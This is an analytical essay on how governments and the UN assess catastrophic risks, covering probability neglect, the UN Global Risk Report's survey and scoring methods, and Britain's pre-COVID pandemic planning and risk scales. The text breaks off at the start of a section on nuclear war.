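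People also have trouble with low probabilities when little emotion is involved. In one study, participants offered to pay about the same for insurance whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million. A government that did the same would spend about as much on a remote danger as on one a hundred times more likely.

Suppose a government can spend £100 million either on vaccinations that will save 500 lives or on preparations that would cut deaths by a tenth in a disaster that kills a million people. If the disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening, the preparations save 100 lives on average. Ministers who picture a million deaths and forget the 0.1% will choose the preparations, and on average 400 more people will die. This is the most serious version of the worry, because no scenario describes the people who would die of ordinary illness.

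Foresight exercises could make the problem worse. Sunstein cites studies in which discussing a very unlikely risk made people more worried, even when most of the discussion was credible reassurance. A workshop that spends an afternoon on engineered viruses might have the same effect on officials. *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2003) adds that people are often far more worried about terrorism than about statistically larger everyday dangers. Overreaction can also be dangerous in itself, and *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser) gives the example of people who drive because they are afraid to fly. Unlike the critics, Sunstein proposes institutions that direct most concern to genuine risks, without necessarily requiring agencies to discuss the worst case.

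The best reply comes from Sunstein's own work on probability neglect, which sometimes leads people to treat a small risk as no risk. When researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 40,000 trips, a plausible number for a lifetime, that chance adds up to about 1%. The two-year horizon that Hilton criticised encourages the same mistake, because a catastrophe with a 0.1% chance each year looks negligible over two years but has a nearly 10% chance over a century.

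Sunstein returned to underreaction after Hurricane Sandy struck the United States in 2012. *Worst-Case Scenarios*, published in The New Republic, lists three causes: people think they are unusually safe, they remember false alarms, and they dismiss possibilities they hate to think about. Complacency can also spread through a group once some members start insisting that nothing can go badly wrong. This could happen in an expert panel as easily as in a coastal town.

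Most of the evidence for overreaction comes from the public considering dangers to themselves, and much of it from what they say they would pay. Sunstein thought experts generally consider probability more carefully, so the argument probably applies better to opinion surveys than to panels of epidemiologists. The argument may still apply to specialists who spend their careers on a single danger. Superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusual accuracy, have given a global catastrophe a much lower probability than such specialists have.

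The vaccination example also depends on the disaster having a 0.1% chance of happening. At 1%, the preparations would save 1,000 lives on average and become the better choice. Sunstein allowed that people who cannot assign probabilities at all might do well to follow the maximin principle, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. That would justify far more attention to catastrophes, but it is a poor rule for a whole budget. It could justify spending almost everything on the single worst danger, and it gives no way to divide money among dangers that could each kill most of humanity.

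Neglect and overreaction can also follow one another. After an earthquake, the share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply, then falls steadily as memories fade. If governments behave the same way, Burrows may be right about the years before a disaster and Sunstein about the years after it. Several decades of spending records would show whether governments follow this pattern.

### Four questions on which the views divide

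1. Were the catastrophes included? Burrows has good evidence that American intelligence analysts included a severe pandemic. The critics can answer that Britain's assessors left out a coronavirus pandemic and settled on a milder influenza. A passing mention of "pandemics" or "AI" should not count for much, because what matters is whether anyone described the extreme version in enough detail to plan for it.

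2. Does group judgement shrink their probability? The critics expect a panel's final estimate to be too low, while Sunstein's work suggests that a vivid danger could push it too high. Records of first answers would show which way discussion moves the estimate, but only real outcomes could show whether the move was an improvement, and for global catastrophes there are none to use. Those who defend scenarios without probabilities can set this question aside for scenario exercises, but not for surveys or registers.

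3. Does official approval soften them? Prítyi, Docherty and Lavery (2021), in *Foresight and Anticipatory Governance in Practice*, a study for the OECD based on interviews with practitioners, concluded that foresight teams need enough independence to include uncomfortable scenarios. Dutch agencies get it through independent status, although ministries fund them, while Singapore's teams rely on leaders who understand why they want to be challenged.

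4. Does inclusion change preparation? If it doesn't, Burrows is right and the answers to the other three questions matter much less. The UK government's *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021) describes the evidence on the impact of foresight as limited. A few governments have arrangements that could supply more. Prítyi and colleagues report that Estonia's Foresight Centre goes back to its old scenarios to compare them with what happened, and that Singapore's finance ministry has a unit whose job is to bring foresight into the budget. The most direct evidence would be a change in spending, stockpiles or law that officials can trace to a particular exercise.

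## How the UN ranks global risks

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed a global risk report in 2021, and the UN has since published two editions. The first appeared on 3 July 2025, according to *UN Global Risk Report Highlights Pandemic and Biorisk Vulnerabilities*, a statement from The Independent Panel, which reviews pandemic preparedness. The survey for that edition ran from February to May 2024, more than a year earlier. The second edition followed on 15 September 2026. Both cover 28 risks, including pandemics, weapons of mass destruction and AI, so they can be used to check whether an official exercise describes these catastrophes in enough detail to plan for them, and whether a large group rates them as unlikely.

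### Choosing and defining the risks

The United Nations relied heavily on the Pardee Center for International Futures at the University of Denver to narrow more than 100 candidate risks to 28. For each candidate, the centre's researchers wrote a definition, reviewed the literature, estimated how likely the risk was to occur by 2050 and analysed how much harm it could do. A risk stayed on the list if it had a "non-negligible probability of occurring" and would do significant harm to people and ecosystems. More than 20 specialists from across the UN reviewed the shortlist, and two committees of the Secretary-General's senior officials endorsed the final version.

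In the report, the UN did not give a figure for "non-negligible", name the rejected risks or print the Denver estimates, so readers can't check whether a rare catastrophe was excluded at this step. This is a smaller problem than the definitions, because pandemics, weapons of mass destruction, AI and asteroid impacts all stayed in.

The UN defined the AI risk as adverse effects, intended or not, of progress in AI and related technologies. It gave inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation as examples and said the list was not exhaustive, but it did not mention loss of control. One respondent could have been thinking of loss of control and another of biased hiring software, and their ratings counted equally. Respondents had to hover over a risk's name to see its definition, so some probably rated the name alone.

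The UN's list of 28 global risks has no separate entry for nuclear war. The entry for weapons of mass destruction names types of weapon (nuclear, radioactive, chemical and biological) but no event, such as their use, so a respondent might have rated a nuclear war, a terrorist attack with nerve gas or the cost of an arms race. "Large-scale war" is a separate entry that can include a civil war.

Pandemics have the clearest definition, which requires global spread, overwhelmed health systems and high mortality. But they overlap with another entry, "biorisks", which covers natural, accidental or deliberate disease outbreaks in people, animals or plants. An engineered virus could count as a biorisk, a pandemic or a weapon of mass destruction.

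### Who answered

The United Nations (2024) sent its questionnaire, which took about 25 minutes, to people it had identified as having professional experience in risk. It told them that they needed no specialised knowledge of any particular risk. Everyone rated all 28 risks, so a virologist's rating of pandemics counted the same as a banker's.

The organisers discarded 675 of the 1,786 responses, mostly because they left too many questions unanswered. That left 1,111, of which 436 came from people classed as risk experts or academics, 387 from civil society organisations, 106 from businesses, 86 from UN staff and 83 from governments. About 46% of respondents were in Europe and North America. Only 15% were in Central, Southern, Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, where more than half of the world's people live.

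### Multiplying likelihood by severity

Respondents rated each risk from 1 to 7 on how likely it was to harm a large portion of humanity by 2050 ("extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely") and how severe the impact would be ("no impact at all" to "extremely severe"). Neither scale defined its points with numbers of deaths or percentages. The horizon of about 26 years suits rare events better than the two years that British officials used for a time.

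The UN multiplies the two ratings, likelihood and severity, to get a single "importance" score with a maximum of 49. The formula appears in its *Risk Explorer*, a website with the survey's results.

Suppose a respondent rates an engineered pandemic 2 for likelihood and 7 for severity, and a deep recession 6 and 5. Multiplying the ratings gives the pandemic 14 and the recession 30. Now suppose, with invented figures, that the pandemic has a 5% chance of killing 800 million people and the recession has an 80% chance of causing one million early deaths. The expected toll is 40 million for the pandemic and 800,000 for the recession, so the pandemic has fifty times the expected deaths but less than half the score. Even if the pandemic would kill everyone on Earth, it would still score 14, because the severity scale stops at 7.

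Multiplying likelihood by severity keeps rare catastrophes out of the top of the table. The tenth-placed risk in 2024 scored 32.6. Even if every respondent rated a risk 7 for severity, it would need an average likelihood of nearly 4.7 to match that. With a likelihood of 4, which the UN labelled "neither likely nor unlikely", it would score 28 and rank below the risk in 23rd place. "Space-based events", a category that includes asteroid impacts and solar storms, came last in 2024. It is probably the closest on the list to a textbook rare disaster.

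The scale also reduces a dissenter's effect on the average. In the earlier example of ten experts who estimated the chance of an engineered virus, one well-informed dissenter raised the average probability about elevenfold. But if nine people rate a risk 2 for likelihood and the tenth rates it 6, the average rises only from 2 to 2.4.

The results do not fully fit the critics' case, though, because respondents as a group did not rate these dangers as unlikely. Severity can't exceed 7, so dividing a risk's importance by 7 gives the lowest average likelihood that respondents could have given it. That minimum is about 4.6 for a new pandemic and 4.4 for both weapons of mass destruction and AI, all above the midpoint of the scale.

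That opinion is startling if they meant a nuclear war or an AI catastrophe before 2050, but ordinary if they meant chemical attacks and misinformation. The UN cannot tell which they meant, so the scores are weak evidence either way about how groups judge extreme events.

### The 2024 ranking and its eleven "Global Vulnerabilities"

In 2024, inaction on climate change came first, with a score of 37.2. A new pandemic came 12th, weapons of mass destruction 16th and AI 17th. Each respondent also rated how well international institutions could identify, reduce and mitigate five randomly chosen risks, so at most about 200 people rated each risk. The preparedness score, out of 7, is the average of the three answers.

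The UN then named 11 risks as "Global Vulnerabilities", meaning that respondents thought them important and institutions poorly prepared. The table shows selected results.

| Risk | Importance rank | Importance score | Preparedness score | Global Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale war | 10 | 32.6 | 4.3 | No |
| Biorisks | 11 | 32.3 | 4.3 | Yes |
| New pandemic | 12 | 32.1 | 4.2 | Yes |
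| Weapons of mass destruction | 16 | 31.1 | 4.2 | No |
| AI and frontier technologies | 17 | 31.0 | 4.1 | Yes |
| Criminal, terrorist and other non-state groups | 18 | 30.8 | 3.9 | No |
| Technology-driven power concentration | 19 | 30.8 | 4.1 | Yes |
| Space-based event | 28 | 23.4 | 3.6 | No |

The ranks make small differences look large. A new pandemic and AI are five places apart, but their scores differ by only 1.1 points. Lowering both of a risk's ratings by about a tenth of a point could reduce its score by that much, so a slightly different group of respondents might have reversed the order.

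Leaving out weapons of mass destruction is hard to justify from these scores. The weapons scored 0.1 higher than AI for importance and 0.1 better for preparedness. The UN also can't have chosen its list from the scores alone, because non-state groups ranked just above technology-driven power concentration in importance and had lower preparedness, yet only power concentration was included. The UN described most of the vulnerabilities as clusters of environmental, societal and technological risks, so the grouping may have mattered as much as the scores. The only political risk on the list is misinformation and disinformation.

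Averaging the three preparedness answers also hides a weakness on weapons of mass destruction. Respondents gave institutions 4.8 for identifying the danger but only 3.8 for limiting the harm, one of the five lowest mitigation scores in the survey. In a nuclear war, early warning would do little to make up for poor mitigation.

Another survey question could have given extreme risks more weight. Respondents chose and ranked the five risks that international institutions should prioritize, so they could put a disaster first because of its severity, even if they thought it unlikely. None of the charts in the 2024 report shows the result.

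### Four scenarios

The UN drew its four scenarios from the vulnerabilities list. Each scenario runs to 2050 and combines one level of international cooperation with one main event.

In "Breakdown", countries have abandoned their climate commitments and major ice shelves collapse. The sea floods coastal cities and makes several small island states uninhabitable, and famine drives people across borders. In "Status Quo", a convincing disinformation video shows a country preparing for war against one of its allies, and many governments wall off their digital networks from one another. In "Progress", a new pandemic breaks out, but governments limit the damage by sharing information, vaccines and protective equipment. In "Breakthrough", a cyber failure cuts off billions of people, but governments and companies resolve it "within hours".

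The UN's scenarios combine four levels of cooperation with four events. Of the 16 possible combinations, the UN published four, with the two worst events in the least cooperative worlds. The only pandemic is therefore in "Progress", where the world handles it well. A health ministry that tested its plans against "Progress" would not find out what happens when countries hoard vaccines, as it might with a harsher scenario such as WHO's "Heartbreak Hotel".

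Nuclear weapons do not appear in any of the four scenarios. AI appears mostly as a useful tool, for instance to monitor environmental change, although in "Breakdown" the countries and companies that have it gain power over those that don't. The published summaries give no death tolls. The scenario team ran the stories through a computer model at the University of Denver but left the results out of the report.

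Scenario designers sometimes add a wild card, a surprising, high-impact event meant to upset the participants' assumptions. The UN's method included a step for this, which the main report described as a look at "potential outlier events". But according to the UN web page on its methods, the wild cards were meant to address the risks for which survey respondents had rated institutions least prepared. Those risks were not really surprises, because a thousand people had already considered them in the survey. Despite the aim stated on the web page, the risk with the lowest preparedness score, a space-based event, is not the main event in any scenario.

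The design makes sense for the UN's purpose, which was to show what cooperation can achieve. The survey's designers at the National University of Singapore expressed a similar view. In the university's *Global risk vulnerabilities an alarming concern* (2025), Olivia Jensen, who contributed to the report, said it suggested that outcomes depend more on how people respond when risks materialise than on the risks themselves.

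That is a fair reading of COVID-19, since countries facing the same virus had very different death rates. It applies much less well to a nuclear war, which could kill tens of millions of people before anyone could organise a response.

### What changed by 2026

The UN collected about 1,300 responses for the second edition between 19 February and 24 April 2026. Climate inaction again ranked first in importance. The UN reports that war rose sharply in importance and AI also rose, while pandemics and biorisks fell more than any other risk.

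allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), a story from the UN's own news service, reports that war climbed 16 places "up the rankings" but does not name the ranking. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026) both specify the ranking of how soon respondents expect each risk. They must be right, because war was already 10th in the importance ranking in 2024 and could have risen at most nine places there.

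War rose in importance too, by at least four places, into the top six. It was the only risk that also ranked in the top six for imminence, links with other risks and lack of preparedness. In 2026 war and geopolitical tension were among the top ten risks in all seven survey regions. Weapons of mass destruction were in the top ten only in North Africa and Western Asia in 2024, but in 2026 they entered it in Central and Southern Asia, Sub-Saharan Africa and Oceania.

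The most widely reported figures are that 36% of respondents expect a large-scale war to affect a significant share of humanity within one year, and 76% within seven. These are shares of respondents, not probabilities of war. If everyone thought that war had a 60% chance of breaking out within seven years, all of them might choose that period, and the figure would be 100%.

The 2024 questionnaire also gave respondents no way to say that a risk would probably never do serious harm. It asked how soon each risk would do so, with answers from "currently occurring" to "after 2050", plus "don't know". The organisers left the "don't know" answers out of the published percentages. If they kept this design in 2026, the 76% overstates the share of respondents who expect a war.

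Comparing the 76% with the 34% who chose "in 1–7 years" for war in 2024 would exaggerate the change, because the 34% excludes everyone who thought large-scale war was already doing such harm.

Some of the other changes in the ranking suggest that respondents were reacting to the news. Xinhua reported that a global financial crisis and supply chain collapse each rose 12 places, while biodiversity decline fell 17 and biorisks fell eight. Species loss is slow and can't have become much less imminent in two years. Biodiversity decline fell partly because every risk that rises pushes others down, but the shift also fits Goodwin and Wright's point about vivid and recent dangers.

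AI's ranking is harder to interpret. In 2026 it entered the top ten in Europe and North America, and respondents ranked it 24th of 28 risks for preparedness, down from 21st in 2024. Unless the UN changed its definition of the risk, AI's rise into the top ten could reflect worry about misinformation or inequality as easily as worry about loss of control.

### Measuring perceptions and setting priorities

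The UN has answered complaints about its rankings by saying that they "measure perceptions of risk" and do not predict anything. Perceptions are worth measuring because they help determine which policies officials and voters will support. The survey is probably a sound record of what some 1,300 professionals worried about in the spring of 2026.

But the UN also uses the results to set priorities. In the first edition, it called the vulnerabilities "important pointers for prioritizing action", and Guterres committed to a second report by the end of 2026, a set of procedures for responding to complex global shocks, and a team to deal with misinformation and disinformation. The team was the only commitment aimed at a single risk, the one that had stood out in the survey as the clearest vulnerability. Guterres presented the 2026 findings as evidence that "must inform our choices".

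The UN could make the rankings a better guide by publishing the Denver researchers' likelihood estimates beside the survey ratings, so that readers could see where opinion and technical assessment differ, and by how much.

In the second edition, the UN cautioned that environmental risks lower down the list had become less visible but no less dangerous, and that issues which draw less attention often lose funding. The same reasoning applies to pandemics, which dropped out of the top ten in every region. In May 2026, a few weeks after the survey closed, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an international expert group, said in *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) that pandemic risk was outpacing investment and that the world was no safer from pandemics.

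## Pandemics: foreseen in general, misjudged in detail

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board gave a similar warning in September 2019, about three months before doctors in Wuhan, China, identified the first COVID-19 cases. Its report, *A World at Risk*, described a fast-moving respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world economy. By March 2024 governments had reported more than 7 million COVID-19 deaths, and the true toll is probably far higher.

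Researchers can compare what officials wrote before the pandemic with what happened, which nobody can do for an AI catastrophe or a war between two nuclear-armed states. The comparison helps answer two of the four questions on which the critics and their opponents disagree: whether exercises described the danger in enough detail to plan for it, and whether describing it changed what governments did.

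### Warnings written before 2020

The American analysts who warned in 2008 of a pandemic thought bird flu was the most likely cause, but they also named the SARS coronavirus. The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2030* (2012) listed a severe pandemic among its "black swans", meaning rare events with very large effects. The next edition, in 2017, included a scenario in which a pandemic in 2023 cuts global travel and slows trade. The date was only three years off, but the analysts did not offer it as a forecast.

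The OECD's *Future Global Shocks* (2011) included pandemics as one of five case studies, alongside financial crises, cyber attacks, solar storms and social unrest. The report focused mainly on how disruptions spread between countries and systems, and contained little about hospital beds or testing. In February 2018 WHO added "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown pathogen, to its list of priorities for medical research, which also included SARS and MERS.

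The closest match came from a German risk analysis, dated 2012, which the federal government sent to parliament in January 2013. It included a pandemic of "Modi-SARS", an invented relative of the SARS virus. Specialists led by the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, wrote the scenario. The virus starts in Asia, reaches Germany with travellers before anyone has raised the alarm, and comes in three waves over three years, until a vaccine is ready. One patient in ten dies. The specialists estimated at least 7.5 million deaths in Germany, about 9% of the population and roughly seven times the share that dies in the British register's pandemic. They expected such an event once in 100 to 1,000 years, or a chance of about 0.5–5% in any five years.

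Researchers outside government had also described a severe coronavirus. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity Institute, the World Economic Forum warned in 2016 that a new disease like SARS could kill tens of millions of people, and the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity, included a worse version of SARS in its 2017 review of global catastrophes.

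So official exercises included the danger of a pandemic, sometimes in an extreme form, and Burrows's point holds well beyond the United States. But the sample is biased, because people went looking for these documents after COVID-19, and nobody has searched as hard for equally confident warnings of disasters that never came. A fair test would take every hazard that a government's foresight teams described in, say, 2010 and count how many occurred.

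### Britain's two entries

British officials split infectious disease into two risks in a classified National Risk Assessment from before 2019, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry later released. COVID-19 matched neither risk. The Cabinet Office assumed that pandemic influenza, one of the two, could make half the population ill and kill up to 750,000 people, with a fifth of workers absent for two or three weeks at the peak. Officials had high confidence in this assessment because they had a lot of evidence.

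The second entry covered emerging infectious diseases. Officials noted that scientists had identified more than 30 new diseases in 30 years. They thought it highly probable that another would appear abroad, and accepted that it might reach Britain before anyone had identified it. Reasoning from SARS, MERS and Ebola, they took as their worst case an outbreak among returning travellers, their close contacts and hospital staff, which they judged "unlikely to present a wider threat to the UK through sustained spread". They had low confidence in this assessment.

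In the 2017 public register, the worst case became several thousand people with symptoms and up to 100 deaths. COVID-19 killed about 51,000 people in the UK in the first six months of the outbreak, more than 500 times as many.

Officials had described a new virus arriving unnoticed. Their mistake was to judge sustained spread unlikely and then leave it out of the worst case. Three contained outbreaks are too few to justify excluding it. If one new disease in five escaped control, and outbreaks were independent, the chance of all three being contained would still be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

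Low confidence should also have made officials more careful about the small chance of a much worse outbreak. Suppose, using invented figures, that they had seen a 95% chance that a new disease would stay contained and kill 100 people, and a 5% chance that it would spread and kill 200,000. The expected toll would have been 95 + 10,000, or about 10,100 deaths, a hundred times the published maximum. Officials did show upper and lower ranges for their scores on the risk chart, but they wrote only one version of the scenario, and other departments took their planning assumptions from it.

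Several people could have caught the error. The government's chief scientific adviser oversaw the assessment, and the prime minister and a committee of senior ministers approved it. The Cabinet Office also listed five expert groups that challenged the evidence, covering behavioural science, chemical and biological weapons, casualties, cyber attacks and natural hazards. None was devoted to naturally occurring disease, although the health department could consult its own network of scientists.

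### How one worst case narrowed the planning

The influenza entry and the emerging disease entry led to quite different preparations. A person with influenza typically infects others within about three days, which is too fast for officials to trace and isolate contacts once the virus is widespread. The influenza plan therefore focused on treating the sick and keeping services running until a vaccine arrived, which the government expected within four to six months. The plan for an emerging disease relied on isolating patients and tracing contacts, but only for a few thousand cases.

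COVID-19 fitted neither plan. It infected millions of people, but it passed from person to person more slowly than influenza does, so large-scale testing and isolation could hold it back, as South Korea showed in early 2020. The first British patient received a vaccine outside a trial in December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Britain needed a testing and tracing system that could grow from thousands of cases to millions, but neither entry had given anyone a reason to build one.

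Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" and that there were "fatal strategic flaws" in how it assessed and managed risks. She also criticised a "damaging absence of focus" on the measures and infrastructure a pandemic would require, above all a scalable system to test, trace and isolate.

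The UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) explains why officials planned around influenza. They reasoned that any new respiratory pathogen would probably share important features with influenza, so they assumed that an influenza plan would overlap considerably with a plan for other respiratory diseases. Influenza was also a sensible first choice because it had caused four pandemics in the past hundred years. The plans did overlap on excess deaths and staff shortages, but much less on slowing the spread, where the influenza planners had least to offer.

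A different way of sorting the risks would have exposed the gap. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Future of Humanity Institute proposed three groups, based on how far a disease spreads and how often it kills:

- diseases that nobody can contain and that kill a small share of patients, such as the 1918 influenza
- diseases that health services can contain but that kill a large share, such as SARS and Ebola
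- diseases that nobody can contain and that kill a large share, such as the Black Death

This scheme groups COVID-19 with the 1918 influenza, even though the viruses come from different families, and planners preparing for that group would have had to ask what they would do without influenza drugs. The researchers thought Britain had no plan for the third group, unless officials had made one in secret. The German specialists' hypothetical virus, which killed one in ten patients, comes close to that third group.

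Hallett also blamed the way ministers were advised. Advisers were not free enough to dissent, groupthink often undermined their advice, and ministers did not question it enough. This finding is the inquiry's clearest support for critics of consensus methods, although it was made in hindsight about a group that turned out to be wrong. Recent experience may have mattered as much as group pressure. The inquiry thought that the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009 had "lulled" the government and its advisers, according to HuffPost UK's *7 Key Points From Covid Inquiry's Damning Report Into Governments' Pandemic Preparation 'Failures'*.

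### What exercises and warnings changed

Britain had rehearsed for both kinds of disease. Officials worked through an outbreak of MERS in Exercise Alice in February 2016. That October, about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a severe influenza pandemic. Its organisers concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were not good enough to cope with one. Officials later told the inquiry that preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken staff away from pandemic work. Hallett found that the government had not learned enough from its exercises or from past outbreaks.

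The American government ran Crimson Contagion between January and August 2019 with officials from federal agencies and a dozen states. In its scenario, tourists bring a new influenza virus home from China, and 110 million Americans fall ill and 586,000 die. The organisers found confusion about who was in charge and shortages of medical supplies. In October 2019, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran Event 201 with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation. Its scenario, in which 65 million people die in 18 months, was closer to what followed because the virus was a coronavirus. The real outbreak began within weeks, so Event 201 came too late to test whether exercises change preparation.

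A more detailed scenario could have revealed, for example, the weakness in Britain's supply of protective equipment. The government relied partly on "just in time" contracts, under which suppliers deliver goods when the buyer needs them. In a pandemic every country needs masks and gowns in the same weeks, so the contracts failed, and Britain spent about £5.5 billion on emergency purchases. A rehearsal would probably have found the problem if its organisers had asked suppliers how many other governments they had promised to serve.

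Germany is the strongest evidence that better scenarios are not enough. Its specialists had described a SARS-like pandemic in detail and at an extreme scale, yet the federal government did not decide to build a national reserve of protective equipment until June 2020. Experience of an outbreak seems to have prepared countries better than written scenarios did. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity Institute noted that countries with SARS outbreaks in the early 2000s had better plans for COVID-19. Those countries differ from Britain and Germany in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

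Germany, and Britain after Cygnus, mostly failed to follow through. Scoring explains much of the British entry on emerging diseases, where officials treated an unlikely outcome as impossible. The clearest failure of imagination was about the government's own response. Hallett called a legally enforced order to stay at home "hitherto unimaginable", and found that planners had paid too little attention to the economic and social effects of pandemic measures. A foresight team that described the virus perfectly but never considered closing schools would have left ministers without any estimate of the harm closure would do.

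Officials had scored an emerging disease as a small event, so nobody had a reason to pay for large-scale testing. The apparently poor follow-through in 2020 was partly a result of that score.

### A top band that starts at 1,000 deaths

Even an accurate scenario of COVID-19 would have scored only 5, the maximum on the register's impact scale, which covers any toll above 1,000 deaths. In the 2023 edition, the UK government gave the same score to more than 2,000 casualties or costs in the tens of billions of pounds. In 2020, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity Institute had described the top score as roughly a 1% mortality rate, which in the UK would mean about 670,000 deaths. Both descriptions may be fair, because the band starts at 1,000 deaths and has no upper limit, and 670,000 is close to the toll of the worst scenario then in it.

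In its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) starts the top band at 5,001 deaths. The table shows how six official scenarios score for deaths on each scale. The first five come from UKHSA, and the last is the register's own pandemic scenario.

| Scenario | Deaths in the UK | Score on the register's scale | Score on UKHSA's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
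| Avian flu outbreak, brought under control | 500 | 4 | 3 |
| Long heatwave | Over 2,000 | 5 | 4 |
| Severe cold and snow | 3,000 | 5 | 4 |
| Winter with several infections peaking together | 60,000 | 5 | 5 |
| New coronavirus pandemic, first year | 100,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Influenza-like pandemic | 840,000 | 5 | 5 |

On the register's scale, a pandemic that kills 840,000 people gets the same score for deaths as a heatwave that kills about 2,000. UKHSA uses a threshold five times higher, which separates the heatwave from the pandemic, but a very bad winter still gets the same score as the pandemic.

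The cap also hides the benefit of preparing. Suppose a vaccine and testing programme cut the pandemic's toll by 99%, from 840,000 deaths to 8,400. The score would stay at 5 on both scales. Reducing a flood's toll from 100 deaths to 30, by contrast, would lower its score from 3 to 2. Officials who had to show progress by lowering scores would therefore have more reason to work on floods than on pandemics.

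UKHSA scores each risk on several measures, including deaths, demand for hospital care and disruption to schools and businesses, and then averages the scores, which narrows the differences further. The winter scenario, with 60,000 more deaths than expected, is rated "significant", one band below the top.

The effect is visible on the published chart. In 2023 the pandemic was the only risk in its square of the grid. In the 2026 edition, the UK government raised the failure of water infrastructure to "catastrophic", after analysis suggested much larger effects on essential services, and the two risks now share a square. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), from a professional body for business continuity, presents them together as the most severe risks facing the country. That may be right for a company planning for staff and supplies. But the chart doesn't show which could kill more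 people. For that, a reader has to consult the individual entries, where the government gives a figure of 840,000 deaths for a pandemic.

### The estimates in 2026

In June 2026, Le Net (2026) reported for GB News, in *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat*, that UKHSA put the probability of an influenza or coronavirus pandemic above 25%, which is higher than the register's 5–25% over five years. Pulse Today's *Novel flu and coronavirus infections remain greatest health security threats*, written for doctors, gives 5–25% for each type of pandemic and applies the band above 25% to heatwaves.

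Pulse Today's version is probably correct. In its text, UKHSA gives a range of likelihoods, from 1–5% to over 25%, for all its respiratory risks, which also include tuberculosis and measles. UKHSA adapted its influenza scenario from the register, which uses the 5–25% band.

The two figures conflict less than they seem to. If an influenza pandemic and a coronavirus pandemic each have a 5–25% chance over five years and are independent, the chance of at least one is between 1 − 0.95² and 1 − 0.75², or about 10–44%. The combined chance could therefore exceed 25% even though neither scenario's does. When a government splits a danger into several entries, each looks less likely than the danger as a whole, so readers need to know how many entries cover pandemics before comparing their likelihood with that of a power cut.

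The definition of the event matters even more. Officials estimate the chance of the reasonable worst-case scenario, not of any pandemic. On a literal reading, 5–25% over five years means that Britain should expect a pandemic with 840,000 deaths once every 17 to 97 years. Britain has had four influenza pandemics and COVID-19 in the past century, but none was that large. The top of the band is close to the 25% chance that past frequency suggests for a pandemic of any severity.

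The register's pandemic forecast is hard to score largely because its scenario is "unmitigated", meaning that neither governments nor the public do anything that successfully slows the disease. In March 2020 Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London estimated that an uncontrolled COVID-19 epidemic would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain. If COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza both count as pandemics of roughly the register's size, two in 108 years gives about 9% over five years, which is within the register's band. But people always react to a deadly disease, so the unmitigated version never quite happens and nobody can score the forecast. Officials could add a checkable estimate, such as the chance that a new infectious disease will be the recorded cause of more than 50,000 deaths in the UK within a year.

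The scenario has changed less than its description. After COVID-19, officials recast it as a more generic pandemic, and a classified assessment released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) describes it as having an "unassumed transmission route". The Cabinet Office's *Pandemic*, the public entry that followed, keeps that phrase but also calls the pandemic respiratory and describes the scenario as "based on an influenza-like illness". A new coronavirus, a gut virus and a sexually transmitted infection are all variations on that scenario.

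UKHSA does give coronavirus its own scenario, but it is surprisingly mild for a worst case. The virus is about as severe and as contagious as the one that caused COVID-19. Ten million people have confirmed infections and 100,000 die in the first year, and an effective vaccine takes around three months to develop and begin rolling out. Britain passed 100,000 COVID-19 deaths in January 2021, less than a year after its first. The agency's worst plausible case is therefore close to a repeat of COVID-19, with a vaccine that arrives more than three times as fast. In 2012, the German specialists planned for a coronavirus as deadly as SARS, which killed about one patient in ten.

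The agency also leaves out Disease X because its analysts considered their method unsuitable for an entirely hypothetical threat. They expect any such disease to resemble one of their scenarios but admit that they cannot guarantee it. British planners made a similar assumption before 2020, when they expected an influenza plan to cover other respiratory diseases. The Cabinet Office, by contrast, includes unknown pathogens in its pandemic rating.

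Other routes of transmission get even less attention. UKHSA acknowledges that it has not written a pandemic scenario for every route, which may skew its results towards respiratory disease. HIV, which spreads mostly through sexual contact, has killed more than 40 million people worldwide over four decades. A similar virus today might look minor in an assessment that covers five years and focuses on sudden emergencies.

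The inquiry wanted a wider range of scenarios. In reply, the UK government said it had brought more outside challenge into the national risk assessment, set up a single Cabinet committee for resilience and designed a National Exercising Programme. These are changes of process, and the exercises will be a better test of preparedness if officials publish what went wrong and whether it was fixed.

Another test of follow-through is how much the government spends. According to Pulse Today, it said in 2026 that it would invest £1 billion over five years in pandemic readiness, including protective equipment, vaccines and testing. UKHSA puts the economic cost of its influenza scenario at £1.9 trillion. At a 5–25% chance of such a pandemic over the same five years, the expected cost is £95–475 billion, so the investment would pay for itself if it reduced that cost by about 1% at the lower likelihood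 or 0.2% at the higher. If the chance were only 1%, the expected cost would be £19 billion and the investment would have to reduce it by about 5%.

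## Nuclear war: studied by scientists, thin in foresight reports

British officials publish an estimated death toll for a pandemic, which planners can challenge, but none for nuclear war, although hardly anyone disputes how bad one could be. At a UN summit in September 2024, governments expressed concern that a nuclear war "could pose an existential threat to humanity". WHO's draft resolution *Effects of nuclear war on public health* (2025) repeated those words. Foresight reports seldom describe such a war. The UN's four global scenarios do not include nuclear weapons, and none of the five case studies in the OECD's *Future Global Shocks* was a war.

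### What Britain's register includes

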